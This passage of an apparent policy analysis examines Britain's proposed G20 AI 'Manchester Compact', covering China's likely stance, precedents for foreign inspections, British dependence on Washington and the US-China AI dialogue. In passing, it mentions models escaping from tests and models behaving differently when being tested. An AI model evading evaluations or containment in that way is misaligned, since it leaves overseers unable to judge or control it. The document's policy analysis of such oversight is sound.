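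China would probably accept about half of what Burnham wants on transparency. Its ambassador told the Security Council in 2023 that countries should be able to warn each other about AI risks, and China has since agreed to an incident channel with the United States. Openness with the public is harder to secure. Zhipu had not published its safety framework by July 2026, two years after it promised to, and Chinese law limits what researchers may tell foreigners about undisclosed software flaws.

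Britain does not yet set much of an example. Its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would require serious attacks to be reported within 24 hours, but Downing Street describes this as a duty for essential services, data centres and IT providers. Its description mentions no duty on developers to report when their own models escape from tests. China might accept a version in which developers report to their own government, which then decides what to pass on. This would still produce some warnings, but governments would often be deciding whether to disclose incidents that embarrassed them.

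The principle of shared benefits sounds close to China's language on equal rights and capacity building, but Burnham's version is about the public, who should gain from better medicine and be safe from criminals, while China's is mainly about giving states equal access to the technology. Chinese negotiators would therefore probably ask for training, computing power and some criticism of export controls. The United States would resist that criticism. According to Rediff, its treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said after the November meeting with Xi that the country would restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China.

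Britain can offer practical capacity building, because Burnham has promised to open AISI's expertise to other countries. AISI could, for example, help a government in Africa or South-East Asia test a model before a hospital uses it. China would find it hard to object in public, although the offer would compete with the AI organisation it wants to set up in Shanghai.

### Who would inspect a Chinese laboratory?

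For China, the most important detail of the plan is who counts as an independent expert. Burnham's third principle does not specify who the experts are, or whether they must be independent of the developer, its government or both.

If independence from the developer is enough, China could say it already complies. China requires companies whose public AI services could influence opinion to undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms with the authorities, while British testing is voluntary. Britain could not easily object that the Chinese examiners work for the state, because AISI's do too. However, it could object that the Chinese assessments deal largely with content, apply to public services rather than models still in the laboratory, and produce results outsiders cannot examine.

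If the experts must be independent of the Chinese government, somebody has to come from abroad. China would almost certainly refuse inspectors from AISI, which works closely with American testers. No international body has the staff or the legal power to do the job. There are, however, precedents for foreign inspectors working in China or on Chinese records:

| Precedent | What the inspectors can see | Conditions |
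|---|---|---|
| International Atomic Energy Agency safeguards, since 1989 | Civilian nuclear sites | The agency chooses from a list that China supplies |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, since 1997 | Chemical plants, including commercial ones | All members accept inspections; a host can protect trade secrets |
| World Health Organization study in Wuhan, 2021 | Sites and data connected with the first Covid-19 cases | A short visit planned with China; some members said they did not get the raw data they wanted |
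| American audit inspections, since 2022 | Accounting firms' files on Chinese companies listed in New York | China agreed after the United States threatened to expel the companies from its stock exchanges |

The chemical inspections are the best template for inspecting an AI laboratory, because the inspectors enter working businesses and have rules for handling commercial secrets. But they look for known substances and compare quantities with a declaration. An AI inspector would have to run a model, try to bring out its full capabilities and judge whether its answers were dangerous. This would teach the inspector a lot about how good the model was.

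The audit case is encouraging because China granted foreign access to the files after refusing for years, partly on grounds of state secrecy. But it did so under the threat of a penalty that would have cut its companies off from American investors. Britain can make no comparable threat, since few Chinese AI developers depend on British customers or capital.

A more modest arrangement could start with open-weight models. AISI can already test these without permission once they are public, as it did with Kimi K3, but by then nobody can recall them. Under the Compact, a developer could promise to give the weights to an outside tester three weeks before release. The usual secrecy objection would be weak, because the developer is about to publish the same weights. If the tester found that the model could attack a hospital network unaided, the developer could delay the release or strengthen the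 safeguards.

The developer would still take a risk. A tester who worked with an intelligence agency could use the three weeks to find the model's weaknesses, or leak the model to a competitor. A group of testers in Singapore might be easier for both sides to accept than AISI. The arrangement would not cover closed models, which include the most capable American ones, so China could reasonably ask what American companies would do in return.

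Britain has had trouble getting this kind of access even from friendly companies. In 2024 Parliament's Science, Innovation and Technology Committee was concerned by suggestions that some developers had not let AISI test their models before release, despite the agreement at Bletchley Park. In *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence*, the committee asked the next government to name any that had refused.

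No official Chinese response to the Manchester Compact is publicly known, at least in English. The closest statement came two weeks before Burnham gave evidence. On 16 November, EconoTimes' *China Rejects Political Divisions in AI, Says U.S. Summit Talks Continue* (2026) reported that the Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning had called for international cooperation on AI governance. In September, Xi had made an equally general request to Burnham for closer coordination in the G20. China seems not to have committed itself either way, and it has little to accept or reject until AISI publishes its standards.

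### Britain's dependence on Washington

Burnham announced a defence partnership with the United States in the same UN speech in which he offered to be an honest broker. A Ministry of Defence taskforce on AI will work with the digital and AI office of the American Department of War. The UK government's *Prime Minister drives global work on artificial intelligence at UNGA* says the two countries will develop systems that their armed forces can use together, protect sea lanes and air space, and "deter our adversaries". It adds that the work will build on AUKUS, the submarine and technology pact with Australia that China has repeatedly condemned. China therefore probably sees Britain more as America's junior partner than as a broker.

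AISI also depends on American cooperation. When the Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, asked in the Commons about the report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute, Burnham replied that AI posed risks to national security but could also help keep Britain safer, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. Anthropic may have been following its government's wishes rather than its own, since the Trump administration blocked early access for AISI until October. Either way, Washington has shown that it can cut off access that much of Britain's standing in AI depends on.

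The United States also depends on Britain to some extent. AISI's American counterpart receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of AISI's budget, according to *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, an Associated Press report carried by WSOC-TV. The Americans therefore benefit from British testing. But they could spend more on their own institute, whereas Britain cannot create a company comparable to Anthropic or OpenAI by next year.

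Hours before Burnham spoke at the UN, Trump told the same assembly that the United States rejected any global scheme to control AI (Stan, 2026, *'Rise to this moment'*). He had already written on social media that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president. Burnham has still tried to find common ground. *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Burnham planned to assure Trump of Britain's "measured approach" and pointed out that Trump had acknowledged some of the risks.

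Britain's past choices suggest that it will not go far beyond what the United States accepts. At the main AI summits, Britain endorsed the texts that the United States endorsed, and both refused to sign in Paris. Britain signed the declaration on military AI in A Coruña although the United States did not, so it can act independently when the text is voluntary and its access to models is not at stake. A Compact without the United States would be a much bigger step, because most of the companies it is meant to influence are American.

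Britain will therefore probably write something voluntary and technical, with the companies doing much of the work. Such a text might also suit Beijing, since China would least like to host the same inspections that Trump would reject as global control. American resistance could make China more willing to sign, but it could also make China's signature less valuable.

### The US–China dialogue

While Britain was preparing its plan, the United States and China began direct talks on AI. The two governments had agreed to the talks in May 2026. The first session took place in September as part of their trade negotiations, according to China's commerce ministry, quoted in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

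During Xi's state visit to Washington later that month, the two sides agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that the next round would be in November. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) reported that Trump and Xi had both agreed to call AI "super intelligence", but Xinhua kept using "artificial intelligence".

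On 10 November Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to Reuters' *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026). He also warned against illusions about the two countries' differences. As far as the Chinese readout shows, Britain's 2025 dialogue with China did not cover testing before release.

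It is unclear whether the November round took place, as there is no public confirmation of a separate session of officials. Trump and Xi did discuss AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and the governments may count that meeting as the next round, since Bessent had said it would advance the dialogue. Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this. "SI" stands for superintelligence, the Trump administration's name for AI.

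The talks show that Trump objects to rules that bind many countries but is willing to discuss at least some risks with China. He said at the summit in Shenzhen that the technology was "almost completely good" but that "we have to watch it". The incident channel, if it is staffed, is also a more practical result than anything Britain and China have announced together. Neither Washington nor Beijing seems to have said which office will run the channel or what counts as an incident.

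### Does anyone need a British mediator?

Trump and Xi do not need Burnham to mediate if they want to agree on an AI rule. They met three times between May and November 2026, and Reuters expected a fourth meeting in Miami. Britain is also poorly placed to mediate, having just warned that China is the state best equipped to attack British infrastructure with AI.

A quarrel over tariffs could interrupt the American channel, however, because its first session was part of trade negotiations. The channel also leaves out the other G20 members, whose hospitals and banks will use American and Chinese models whatever those two governments decide. If Washington and Beijing agreed on a definition of an AI incident, for example, someone would still have to find out whether India, Brazil and the EU could use it. Britain could do this as chair of the G20, since the chair prepares the drafts and decides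 how much time each subject gets. This work is closer to drafting than to mediation, and it does not require China to regard Britain as neutral.

Robert Booth of The Guardian, quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, compares Burnham's ambition with Harold Macmillan's role as a go-between for Kennedy and Khrushchev. Macmillan was also an American ally, but he helped bring about the 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The negotiators succeeded partly because they left out underground tests, since they could not agree on how to inspect for them. Governments could detect most of the other tests from abroad.

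The comparison is useful because it suggests that AI rules could start with what outsiders can observe, such as the behaviour of a released model. It is less encouraging about China, which refused to sign the 1963 treaty and tested its first bomb the following year. Britain also had its own nuclear weapons to negotiate over in 1963, whereas today it controls no comparable frontier AI developer. Tom Ough of UnHerd, also quoted by The Week, therefore suggests that it gain leverage by building on open-weight models and greatly expanding its data centres.

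People close to the government disagree about the plan's chances. One source told Politico that success would be a huge victory for middle powers, influential countries such as Britain and Canada that cannot match the United States or China. A senior figure said Britain needed something like the coalition of the willing, the group of countries that has been planning security guarantees for Ukraine. A Labour MP called the approach a mess and said Beijing and Washington had no idea what Britain wanted from the G20.

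The MP's complaint was fair in early December 2026, because a foreign government could not tell from four general principles what it would have to do. Britain could answer it within weeks by publishing clear standards. The idea of a coalition of the willing has a deeper problem, because if it means countries can go ahead without China, Britain would repeat what it did on testing at Bletchley Park.

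### The G20 after 2008

Burnham's model for the Compact is the G20's response to the financial crisis. He told the UN that governments had agreed on principles, each had applied them at home in its own way, and the approach had worked.

When Gordon Brown hosted the G20 in London in April 2009, the leaders agreed to treble the International Monetary Fund's lending resources to $750 billion. They also turned a small group of financial officials into the Financial Stability Board and brought in China and other emerging economies. China joined the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, in the same year. In 2010 the committee agreed that banks should hold more capital against losses, and members then wrote the standard into their own rules. China prefers this method because each state keeps control of its own law.

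The results were less impressive where governments had a reason to break their commitments. In November 2008 G20 leaders promised not to raise new trade barriers for a year. By the following March, the World Bank had found that 17 G20 members had introduced measures restricting trade. Members were also slow to implement the banking rules, and Britain postponed the last part until January 2027. If an AI agreement took as long to implement, the models it was written for would have been obsolete for years by the time it took effect.

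The comparison with 2008 also fails because the United States led the financial effort. President George W. Bush called the first leaders' summit, whereas Trump opposes global rules on AI. When the leaders met in 2008, the damage was already visible everywhere, and safer banks in one country generally helped the others. A government that slows its own AI companies may let a rival overtake them.

Regulators in 2008 also already had the legal power to examine banks, and could express a bank's capital as a percentage of its risks. Banks sometimes manipulated the figures, but regulators did not have to deal with the problem that some AI models now behave differently when they are being tested. No country has comparable experience in supervising frontier AI developers.

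Finance might still be a good place to begin. Smout and Piper report in *UK PM Burnham to highlight ‘huge risks’ of frontier AI* that Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, called in November for more international cooperation to test new AI models. Bailey also chairs the Financial Stability Board, which already includes British and Chinese officials. They could agree on how to report AI failures that spread between banks, even if they haven't settled who may inspect AI laboratories.

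China gained substantially from the G20's response in 2009, which gave it seats in bodies that had previously set standards without it. Britain could make a similar offer now by supporting Chinese membership of the international network of AI safety institutes, at least for the network's less sensitive work. Burnham has offered AISI's help to "other countries", but Downing Street has not said whether China is one of them.
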